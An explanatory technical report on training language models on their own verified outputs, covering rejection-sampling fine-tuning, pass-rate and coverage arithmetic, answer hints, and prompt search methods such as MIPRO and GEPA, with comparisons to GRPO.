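# Training a language model on its own verified outputs, found by search over samples and prompts

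## What does it mean to train a model on its own verified outputs?

Training a language model on its own verified outputs can improve it at a task without asking people to write new answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and developers train the model to imitate the ones that passed. The method needs tasks that a program can check automatically with little compute, such as sums with a known answer or code with a test suite. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard method for training agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by operating software.

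### Sampling, pass rates and fine-tuning

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every text that might follow it. It works one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Sampling from the model means drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Two samples from the same prompt usually differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Higher values spread the draws more widely, as Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues explain in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), while lower values favour the most likely tokens.

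A model solves a problem with some probability, called its pass rate, which depends on the prompt as well as on the model and the problem. Asking whether the model can solve the problem is therefore slightly misleading. The average pass rate over many problems is pass@1. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct, and it can be much higher than pass@1. For a problem with a pass rate of 2%, 100 independent samples include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

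The default prompt is the plain instruction that people will eventually use with the model. At first, the model does badly with this prompt. A search prompt is an instruction, a set of worked examples or a hint that developers use only while generating data, because it makes correct outputs more likely.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine all these probabilities. Developers supply pairs of prompts and outputs and adjust the parameters to reduce the negative log-likelihood, −log p(output | prompt), which makes the chosen outputs more probable. The goal is to also change what the model does on problems outside the training set, which happens because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

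### The loop and its notation

One round goes as follows.

1. Collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Sample several outputs for each problem under the search prompt (in the simplest version this is just the default prompt).
3. Run the verifier, the automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output.
4. Keep the accepted outputs and drop the rest.
5. Pair each kept output with the default prompt.
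6. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.
7. Measure the pass rate under the default prompt on unseen problems.

The rules for accepting an output vary. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the two most common rules, accepting a mathematical solution if its final answer matches the known answer and a program if it passes all its tests. Neither rule checks the reasoning. Agents' attempts often have to meet more conditions. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about weather data, accepts an attempt only if it gets full marks from the verifier, includes a recorded call to the right tool and gives a validly formatted answer. It then keeps at most two attempts per question, preferring shorter ones with fewer errors. A model with 4 billion parameters earned full marks with the required tool call in 31.7% of its attempts, and one with 27 billion did so in 55.0%.

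Write x for the problem, s for the search prompt, d for the default prompt and y for an output. Let V(x, y) equal 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. The accepted outputs then follow the distribution

q(y | x) = p(y | x, s) · V(x, y) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the sum of p(y | x, s) · V(x, y) over all outputs, is simply the probability that the verifier accepts one sample. Nobody has to calculate q. Drawing from p and discarding the rejects produces exact draws from it. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the name of the language-model method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, to their usage. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the accepted outputs, now under the default prompt:

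L(θ) = − E over x, E over y drawn from q(y | x), of log p_θ(y | x, d)

with θ standing for the parameters. This is the cross-entropy between q and the model, an observation that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes about this whole family of methods, and it is lowest when the model reproduces q exactly. Suppose training got that far. The model's pass rate on the training problems, under the default prompt, would then equal the share of accepted outputs that are correct. That share is the verifier's precision. Its recall, the share of correct outputs that it accepts, does not enter into this limit, though a verifier with low recall wastes samples and may let through only some kinds of correct answer.

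Real training sets depart from the formula because easy problems supply most of the data when developers draw the same number of samples per problem and keep every sample that passes. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 samples for each of 100 problems, 34 of them hard, and only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples came from the hard problems. A cap per problem, like the one in *Zephyrus-R1*, reduces the imbalance, but it doesn't help with problems where Z(x) is zero, because they contribute no data.

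### One coding problem, one round

In an invented example, the task is to write a function that returns a non-negative integer x in base b, as a string. The verifier runs three tests: 8 in base 3 should give "22", 9 in base 3 should give "100", and 7 in base 2 should give "111". Under the default prompt, which only describes the task, the model mostly writes code that calls a nonexistent library function. The search prompt puts two similar solved problems before the description, and the developers draw three samples.

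The first program repeatedly divides x by b, collects the remainders, reverses their order, and returns "0" when x is 0. It is correct and passes. The second leaves out the reversal. It passes two of the tests because "22" and "111" read the same in both directions, but it returns "001" for 9, so the verifier rejects it. The third reverses the digits correctly but has no special case for zero. When x is 0, its loop never runs and it returns an empty string. None of the tests uses zero, so the verifier accepts the program, which is a false positive.

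Two outputs pass the check and one of them is correct, so precision in this batch is one half. Recall is 1 because the only correct program passed. The developers then remove the solved examples from the prompt, pair each program with the description alone, and fine-tune the model on these pairs. The model becomes more likely to write the division loop under the default prompt, which is an improvement, but half of the training signal on this problem also pushes it toward the version that fails at zero.

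Bugs like the one in the invented example, which one more test would have caught, also occur in real model outputs. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) describes a GPT-3.5 solution that passed all the tests for its problem but failed when x was 0. An extended version of the benchmark, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 tests to each problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced HumanEval+, reports that the larger test suites caught a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had missed.

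### How a model can learn from itself

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and Block (2024) study the case where a model serves as its own verifier. They point out that self-improvement cannot create information that is not already in the model, but argue that a model can still learn from its own outputs because models are often better at recognising a good output than at producing one. Training can then move probability onto outputs that the model already rates highly, so that a single sample gives an output that previously took a search to find.

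An external verifier can give the model new information, because an answer key or a test suite contains facts about the problem that the model may lack. We can measure how much the filter adds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Between q and p(y | x, s), it is exactly log(1/Z(x)). This is about 2.3 bits for a problem where the verifier accepts one sample in five, and zero where it accepts every sample.

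Separately, searching over prompts reduces the number of samples needed to find correct programs. Suppose a correct program appears once in a thousand samples under the default prompt and once in five under the search prompt. Finding four correct programs would then take about twenty samples with the search prompt and about four thousand with the default prompt. Fine-tuning on those programs makes them likely under the default prompt too. The model already had the knowledge to write them but rarely used it under that prompt.

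In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), researchers trained GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own attempts at long tasks, once with a filter and once without. The filtered version averaged 0.421 across several benchmarks. The unfiltered version averaged 0.205, which was worse than the model's score before this training. The size of that drop is a little surprising. If generation and training use the same prompt, training on a model's own unfiltered samples should on average leave its parameters unchanged, since the expected gradient of the log-likelihood over those samples is zero. A small sample and repeated passes over it could account for some of the damage, but that is a guess. The experiment covers one model and one small dataset, so the ratio between the two scores is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that self-generated text has little value as training data unless it is filtered.

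### Where the method came from

The idea of searching for good answers and then training on them came from games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. A tree search guided by a neural network found better moves than the network could choose alone. The network learned to imitate those moves, and the improved network then guided the next search. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models in *STaR*, with a check on the final answer in place of the tree search. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple one-round version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the existing solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then drew 100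 new solutions per training question and added the correct ones that used different equations to the training data. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Singh and colleagues repeated the loop on larger models a few months later.

### Copying a stronger model

Developers often train a model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" model, which is called distillation. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists distillation and training on a model's own data as the two main ways to build such datasets automatically. Both can use the same filter. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three software environments and kept only the runs that passed every unit test, about a quarter of the total. In the notation above, the only change is that the teacher's distribution replaces p(y | x, s).

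A teacher can supply correct outputs for problems on which the student's own pass rate is zero under every prompt anyone has tried. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% accuracy when Yuan and colleagues trained it on correct solutions pooled from several models, most of them stronger, compared with 41.7% when they used only its own samples. The pool was also larger and more varied, so the teachers' strength may not explain all of the difference. However, distillation requires a stronger model, so it isn't an option for a developer whose model is already the best available. The stronger model's owner must also permit the copying, which Lambert notes is a matter for licences and terms of service.

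### Filter or reward

Reinforcement learning also starts from sampled outputs and a verdict on each. It treats the verdict as a reward, a number that determines how strongly and in which direction the update moves that output's probability. In the basic version, the update follows the average of r · ∇ log p(y | x), where r is the reward and ∇ log p is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. If r is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, the rejected outputs contribute nothing and the model trains only on the accepted ones, as it does with filtering. Zelikman and colleagues point this out about their own method. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls rejection sampling arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

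In practice, reinforcement learning usually learns something from failures too. The popular algorithm GRPO draws a group of samples for each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight outputs are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect, whereas a filter would add all eight to the training set. Reinforcement learning is also normally on-policy, which means it trains on samples from the current version of the model and draws new ones as the model changes. Filtered fine-tuning draws one large batch from a fixed model, then trains on it. Singh and colleagues argue that separating these steps makes the method easier to run on very large models.

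Researchers disagree about whether methods more complex than filtering, such as GRPO, are worth using. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. Filtering alone raised the average to 52.3%, filtering with a correction for slightly outdated samples raised it to 56.1%, and GRPO raised it to 56.3%. The filtered runs learned faster at first, but their outputs became less varied and they fell behind. Chaudhry found a much wider gap on a synthetic counting task. With the same 73 problems and the same verifier, GRPO reached 77.8%, while filtered fine-tuning reached 66.9%, no better than the 67.3% the model scored before training. These scores come from always choosing the most likely token. Accuracy on random samples did rise after filtering, but it rose further in a control run that rewarded the answer's format and ignored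 its correctness. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the filtered method's lower score, since that method received 27 tuning runs and GRPO received none.

Differences in setup may explain much of the disagreement between the two results. Xiong and colleagues drew fresh samples at every iteration from a pool of about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry sampled once from the original model and made several passes over the outputs for at most 100 problems. When he resampled three times, filtering recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. A single round on a small problem set is probably the weakest form of the method, and much of the improvement people credit to the reward probably comes from fresh samples and a wide supply of problems. Chaudhry did not test resampling at every step, so his experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from learning from failures.

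Many developers use both fine-tuning on verified outputs and reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, begins with several rounds of fine-tuning on verified attempts, then switches to reinforcement learning with rewards from task-specific verifiers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places the fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the model generates four candidate solutions per question. The developers favour questions on which the candidates agree, and train a clean copy of the earlier model on the resulting data.

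## How can correct answers be found for problems a model usually gets wrong?

A filter can only keep correct outputs that the model has actually produced. For a problem the model usually gets wrong, developers can leave the general instruction as it is and draw more samples. If that finds nothing, they can add a hint to that one problem, such as its answer or the opening lines of a solution. (Finding a better instruction for a whole task is a different kind of search, with its own methods.)

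### How many samples does it take?

If p is the pass rate on a problem, one sample fails with probability 1 − p. When the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one correct output is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Solving for k gives the number of samples needed for a coverage of c:

k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 35 samples give a roughly even chance of at least one correct answer, 114 give a 90% chance and 228 give a 99% chance. The first correct answer takes 50 samples on average, but there is a 36% chance that the first 50 are all wrong. When the pass rate p is small, a 90% chance takes about 2.3/p samples, so halving p doubles the number of samples needed.

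The formula holds for one problem at a time, and putting an average pass rate into it can greatly overstate coverage. Suppose the average over 1,000 problems is 2%. If every problem has a pass rate of 2%, then 114 samples each will solve about 900 of them. If the model always solves 20 of the problems and never solves the other 980, no amount of sampling will solve more than 20. Using the average never understates coverage, because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p.

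Problems in real sets vary so much in difficulty that repeated sampling can solve far fewer of them than the average pass rate suggests. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled several models up to 10,000 times per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B had an average pass rate of 0.02%. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved about 86% of them with 10,000 samples per problem. It solved 7.1%, still more than 300 times its single-sample pass rate. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems with the same number of samples, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

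Developers also have to estimate coverage from a limited number of samples. If C of N samples are correct, the obvious method is to replace p with C/N in the formula, but this gives estimates that are too low on average. Brown and colleagues use an unbiased formula from earlier work by Chen and colleagues:

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples, out of the N drawn, that contain no correct sample. Each group is itself a fair draw of k samples, so the estimate is correct on average. If one of ten samples is correct and k = 5, half of the groups include it, so the estimate is 50%, compared with 41% from the obvious method.

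When C is zero, the estimate is zero too, but the model may still be able to solve the problem, since "never solved" usually means not solved in a limited number of attempts. A problem with a pass rate of 2% has a 7.5% chance of failing 128 times in a row. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. When they evaluated the same model on this set, its average pass rate was 0.57%.

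### Which samples to draw and keep

At a temperature of zero, every sample is the same, so drawing more doesn't help. Sampling at higher temperatures produces more correct answers, but some follow from bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and consistently got worse models than with their usual low setting. On addition problems, the written working gradually became meaningless. They used GPT-J, a weak model by current standards, and the finding may not carry over to stronger ones. Qu and colleagues sampled at 0.8 and still trained their model successfully.

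The number of samples per problem matters more for hard problems than for easy ones. If a set has 50 easy problems with a pass rate of 80% and 50 hard ones with a pass rate of 2%, drawing 100 samples per problem would give about 4,000 correct outputs for the easy problems and 100 for the hard ones. The hard half of the set would then supply about 2.4% of the data. The samples Chaudhry kept were also skewed towards easy problems, but less severely.

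A cap of four accepted outputs per problem would leave 200 outputs from easy problems and about 96 from hard ones, since few hard problems had more than four to begin with. Hard problems would then supply about a third of the data. Stopping sampling on each problem once it reaches the cap would be better still. The easy problems would need about five samples each, leaving enough of the original 10,000 to give every hard problem 195 samples. This would raise the chance of solving a given hard problem at least once from 87% to 98%. With an imperfect verifier, the extra attempts would also give wrong outputs more chances to pass.

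There is some evidence from reinforcement learning that easy problems can crowd out hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 of their hard problems and reached a pass rate of 13.6% on them. The rate fell to 8.2% when they added 256 easier problems, and to 2.2% when they added 1,000. Coverage on the hard problems levelled off early in the mixed runs, so slower learning doesn't fully explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to "ray interference", in which updates tend to favour problems on which the model already earns reward. Filtered fine-tuning could suffer more than GRPO, because it keeps training on problems that the model always solves, while GRPO ignores them.

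But the easy problems also helped. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, the pass rate was 49.6% after training on hard problems alone and 61.9% with the 1,000 easier ones added. The right cap therefore depends on whether developers mainly want better results on hard problems or on typical ones.

Two identical outputs have the same effect on training as one output with double the weight. A faithful sample of the model's correct outputs would include duplicates, but removing them gives rarer solutions more relative weight, which is usually what developers want. Yuan and colleagues keep only solutions with different equations. This rule is stricter than comparing text, since it also removes solutions that reword the same calculation.

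Tencent trained *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, its July 2026 model for robots and other physical agents, using a shallow search over a very large pool of questions. It drew only four samples per question. The tasks ranged from multiple choice to marking objects in an image, so each had its own reward threshold for counting an answer as correct. A language model then judged the reasoning and rejected traces that were incoherent or repetitive, or that took shortcuts. About a million examples passed all the filters. Each question could supply at most four, so the pool must have held at least about 250,000 questions.

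Drawing four samples per problem finds a correct answer for 94% of problems with a pass rate of 50%, but for only 8% of those with a pass rate of 2%. The developers also preferred questions on which the samples agreed, which would have skewed the data further toward easy questions. Sampling this way is reasonable for collecting good reasoning on questions the model can often answer, but it helps little with the rest. The final model went through more reinforcement learning afterwards, so its benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of training on this data.

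### Showing the model the answer

At a pass rate of 0.01%, a 90% chance of one success takes about 23,000 samples. It then makes more sense to change the prompt for that problem. *STaR*, the 2022 method of Zelikman and colleagues, does this by showing the model the answer and asking for reasoning that reaches it, a step they call rationalization. The full procedure is:

1. Put a few worked examples, ten in most of the experiments, before each question. Have the model write its reasoning and an answer.
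2. Keep the outputs whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt and ask for the reasoning again.
4. Keep the new output if it ends in the correct answer, but delete the hint from the stored prompt.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept in steps 2 and 4.
6. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops improving.

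Without steps 3 and 4, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because the remaining ones supply no data. Putting the correct answer in the prompt as a hint makes a matching answer much more likely, but it also weakens the filter. If nearly every output ends in the hinted answer, checking the answer removes almost nothing and no longer provides evidence that the reasoning is good. The correct answer still gives the model new information, but through the prompt instead of the filter.

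Rationalization helped on some tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% and the share of training questions that supplied data from 69.7% to 86.7%. On two-digit addition, a single round with rationalization raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. Rationalization also let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, instead of having to master each length before making progress on the next.

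On GSM8K word problems, accuracy was 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with rationalization and ten extra rounds. Rationalized solutions covered only 0.5% of the training problems, although the model was failing most of them. Apparently, it could rarely write a solution that reached the right number even when the prompt included that number.

### Hints that stop short of the answer

Qu and colleagues gave their model the beginning of a human-written solution. For each hard problem, they tried prefixes of several evenly spaced lengths and chose the shortest one from which the model reached the correct answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They prompted the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it ended. They then ran reinforcement learning on an equal mix of problems with and without the prefixes.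 They never trained the model to reproduce the human text.

The researchers' explanation is that the prefix brings the model to a point from which it can sometimes finish the solution, and training makes it better at finishing from there. Without the prefix, the model then only has to reach a similar point by itself. It helps that reasoning models often revisit earlier steps, because their attempts from the prefix then also include work on earlier parts of the solution.

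The table gives the results in per cent. The hard set consists of the training problems, so AIME is the better test of whether the improvement generalises.

| Training on the hard problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no prefixes | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, half with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
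| Fine-tuning on the prefix plus the model's own correct completion | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the full human solution | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 |

Prefixes helped reinforcement learning, especially at pass@16. Fine-tuning on a prefix and a verified completion, the closest of these to the method in this report's title, did much worse and left the AIME score ten points below the starting model's. But it also trained the model to write the human prefix, in a style the model would rarely use itself. The poor result may therefore be due more to imitating unfamiliar text than to training on outputs found with a hint. Testing a version in which the model rewrote the whole solution in its own words would help separate the two explanations.

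*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) revealed even less to the model, only its own earlier attempt and whether it was correct. The model attempted each of 10,000 questions once and answered about half correctly. Each attempt was followed in the prompt by a sentence that proposed rephrasing it if it was correct, or rejected it and started over if it was wrong. The model then wrote three revisions of each attempt, and the researchers kept 6,000 with correct answers.

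Those 6,000 probably include few wrong attempts that revision corrected. The researchers count 6,000 training questions for this stage, which suggests one revision per question. If most of the 5,000 correct attempts stayed correct after rephrasing, revision corrected only about 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong ones.

The researchers trained the model to write these revisions, and also to write the whole sequence of attempt, verdict and revision from the question alone. In a second stage, the model attempted 9,000 more questions once each. A frozen copy of the model, given the attempt and the verdict, assigned new probabilities to every token of the attempt. Training moved the model toward those probabilities, so it received feedback on individual tokens as well as on the whole output.

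Across eight mathematics and coding benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 49.8% before training, 57.6% after the first stage and 60.3% after the second. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same pool of 15,000 questions reached 54.3%, and GRPO reached 53.1%. All the methods generated a similar amount of text. GRPO made only one pass over the questions, and He and colleagues acknowledge that more passes might improve its results.

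The advantage over ordinary filtering is meaningful, but it depends on the first stage of training. Before any training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by only 1.1 points when it revised its attempts, even though a second try should help somewhat by luck alone. After the first stage, revising raised accuracy by 5.0 points. When the researchers skipped that stage, the second improved results only marginally.

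### Finding answers without an answer key

The methods so far need known answers or tests. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) used agreement between samples instead. A larger model wrote one question per mathematical document, and 551 of these questions became the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base answered each question eight times with the document in its prompt. If at least four answers agreed, the researchers trained the model to produce the reasoning behind the most common answer without seeing the document. Otherwise, they skipped the question. Having the document in the prompt raised accuracy on the training questions from 35.8% to 70.1%.

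Agreement fails as a check when the samples share a mistake or when the correct answer is rare. If the pass rate with the document is 70%, at least four of eight samples will be correct 94% of the time, but at 20% this happens only 6% of the time. So the document has to make the correct answer common before the filter will usually accept it, whereas an answer key can identify one correct output among thousands.

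Training raised the model's accuracy when answering without documents from 46% to 62% on 50 held-out questions. Without the agreement filter, it reached 54%. The difference between 62% and 54% is only four questions, and the reference answers came from a majority vote by the larger model. On four public benchmarks, scored by a majority vote over eight samples, the average rose from 20.2% to 35.4% with the filter and to 31.1% without it. When a single most likely output was scored instead, the filtered method averaged 40.0% and a similar unfiltered one averaged 40.3%.

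Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on reasoning written with the document, and it is uncertain how much the filter adds. The experiment may understate how much the filter can help, because Stein and colleagues had already removed questions on which fewer than five of eight samples agreed, even from the "unfiltered" runs.

### Reasoning that only justifies the answer

The main objection to answer hints is that a model can work backwards from the answer and write something that only sounds like a reason. Zelikman and colleagues found such reasoning among outputs with correct answers. For example, when asked where a person can gain knowledge other than from school or text, the model restated the question and answered "meeting" without giving an argument.

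Another question was about a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that he was at a train station because that was the hinted answer. This happened in experiments where some training examples still contained hints, and the model had apparently learned that the hint was always right. Deleting the hint and training on such an output teaches the model to draw conclusions that its reasoning doesn't support.

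Hints are riskier when the answer key is wrong. Developers give hints for problems the model fails, and it fails some of these only because of an error in the key. Brown and colleagues found that only one problem in their GSM8K sample had no matching output from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and its answer was mislabelled. Ordinary sampling will usually drop such a problem because no output matches the key. If the model is given the wrong answer as a hint, it may argue for that answer, and the filter will accept the output.

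The practical damage from this is harder to judge. The improvement on CommonsenseQA is weak evidence that rationalized reasoning is sound, because a model can also improve there by learning from the answers alone. Fine-tuning GPT-J on only the answers raised its accuracy to 60.0%. Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank explanations, who tended to rank the trained model's above the original model's. But the trained model had not used rationalization, so the ranking doesn't show whether rationalized reasoning is sound.

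Addition is a better test because wrong working rarely leads to the right sum. After training with rationalization, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums even though it had never trained on numbers that long, so it must have learned something about the procedure.

The simplest safeguard is to remove outputs that mention the hint. Stein and colleagues told their model not to refer to the document, then discarded reasoning that mentioned it anyway. They also dropped questions containing words such as "passage" or "text". This catches explicit references, but not unacknowledged use of a fact the model could only have got from the document.

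Removing all traces of the hint can do harm, though. Qu and colleagues told their model to use the partial solution without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. The model then solved more problems when given the partial solution but fewer without it. The two findings are compatible if the model should leave out phrases like "according to the document" but still work through the hint's content in its own words, since otherwise it practises only the second half of the solution.

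Another check is to compare the trained model's accuracy with and without the hint. In Stein and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on unfiltered reasoning scored 74% with the document and 54% without it. The model trained on reasoning that passed the agreement filter scored 68% and 62%. They take the smaller gap as a sign that the filter removed reasoning that relied on the document. But almost half of the narrowing came from a lower score with the document, so the score without it matters more.

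Giving the model a more informative hint than the bare answer may also help. He and colleagues tested a related method in which the model acts as its own teacher after seeing a worked solution. The method performed much worse when the teacher saw only the final answer.

Developers could check more directly by taking each output found with a hint, cutting its final answer, and having the model finish from the remaining reasoning several times without the hint. If the reasoning supports the answer, most completions should reach it. In the example of the man waiting for his wife, they would probably end with "airport" instead, so the developers could discard the output.

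## How does searching for a better prompt produce more correct examples?

A program can search for a better instruction or a better set of worked examples, which can raise the pass rate across a whole task, whereas a hint helps with one problem. If the pass rate rises from 2% to 30%, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of at least one correct output falls from 114 to 7.

The search also uses samples, typically a few thousand. At these pass rates, a correct output takes 50 samples on average before the search and 3.3 after it, so a search that used 4,000 samples would save as many samples as it used after about 86 correct outputs.

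### Prompt search as optimization

Given n problems, prompt search looks for the prompt s with the highest mean verifier score:

score(s) = (1/n) · Σᵢ E over y drawn from p(y | xᵢ, s), of V(xᵢ, y)

When the verifier only accepts or rejects, prompt search looks for a prompt that increases the share of samples it accepts. The model's parameters stay fixed. Because prompts are made of words rather than adjustable numbers, most methods write candidate prompts, try them on some of the problems and keep the best.

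Developers divide the problems into three sets. They use the training problems to write candidate prompts, the validation problems to choose between them, and the test problems only to measure the final choice. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version of this method. A program runs the current prompt on the training problems, then gives the prompt and the wrong answers to a language model. That model writes several revisions, and the program selects among them by their validation scores. The program runs this cycle at most three times. The researchers tried the method with 100, 200 and 300 problems, half for training and half for validation.

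The test set is necessary because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose twelve prompts all have a true pass rate of 30% on every problem, and each gets one sample on each of 50 validation problems. Each score then has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and the highest of the twelve will on average be about ten points too high. Real searches show a smaller effect. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation problems but only 5.2 on test problems.

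Developers who plan to collect training data by drawing many samples per problem should compare prompts by coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct output, rather than by mean score. Suppose one prompt has a pass rate of 60% on half the problems and zero on the rest, and another has a pass rate of 20% on all of them. The first has the higher mean, 30% against 20%. But with 20 samples per problem, it yields correct outputs for only half the problems, while the second yields them for about 99%. Measuring coverage does take more samples per candidate prompt.

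### Worked examples from the model's own successes

The simplest kind of prompt search puts the model's verified outputs back into its prompt. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, use a version from DSPy, a software framework for building programs out of language-model calls. The method is called bootstrapping with random search:

1. Split the problems into training and validation sets.
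2. Run the model on the training problems with the current prompt.
3. Keep the runs whose final answer passes the check.
4. Draw several small random subsets of these runs, and build a prompt from each by inserting the runs as worked examples.
5. Score every prompt on the validation problems and return the best.

The searches tried six prompts, each with up to three examples per model call. The examples can show the model what format to answer in and how much reasoning to write, which a short instruction may leave unclear.

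The method needs a few successes to start from, and it can copy mistakes into the prompt. In a program that writes two search queries and then an answer, the verifier checks only the answer, so a run with a poor query can still become an example.

### Searching over instructions and examples together

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced MIPRO, which searches over instructions as well as examples. Its successor, MIPROv2, collects sets of examples from successful runs, has a language model propose instructions, and then looks for the best combination.

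Testing every combination of instruction and example set would take a lot of compute. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2026) ran MIPROv2 with 12 candidate sets of examples and 6 candidate instructions. That makes 72 combinations for a program with one model call and 5,184 for a program with two, but the search had only 12 trials. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a fast statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to choose the most promising untested combination, tests that combination and updates the predictions.

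Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the original MIPRO on seven programs built on Llama-3-8B. It beat the baseline optimizers on five, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

### Revising the prompt after reading the failures

The model's reasoning and the verifier's error messages often show why an attempt failed, which a score alone does not. GEPA, the prompt optimizer that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025), uses both the reasoning and the error messages. Its budget is a number of rollouts, where a rollout is one attempt and its check.

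1. Set aside some problems for validation, and score the starting prompt on each of them.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
3. Run it on a small batch of training problems. Record the model's reasoning, the scores and any text the verifier produces, such as compiler errors.
4. Give all of this to a language model and ask it to revise the prompt.
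5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If it scores higher than before, add it to the pool and score it on every validation problem.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation average.

The choice in step 2 strongly affects the results. A search that always revises the best prompt tends to get stuck after one good idea, so GEPA also keeps prompts that do well on problems where the best one fails. Suppose there are eight validation problems. Prompt A solves the first six, prompt B solves the last four, and prompt C solves the first three. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does and more. It keeps A and B, which form the Pareto set, the prompts that no other prompt outdoes in this way. It then picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, in proportion to the number of problems on which each has the top score. On four tasks with the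 model Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%, compared with 47.8% for MIPROv2 and 48.9% for GRPO. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them for validation. The prompts GEPA found with Qwen3-8B also raised the average of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model, by 9.0 points, so developers may be able to run the search on a cheaper model.

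Much of the improvement came from tasks whose starting prompts explained very little. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages, the starting prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini explained that the query should look for documents the first search had missed, such as by searching for a whole region's population when the summary covers only one parish. That model's HotpotQA score rose from 38.0% to 69.0%. Its accuracy rose less on AIME 2025, where the problems need less explanation, from 49.3% to 59.3%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 27.3% to 32.0% with GEPA and to 38.0% with GRPO.

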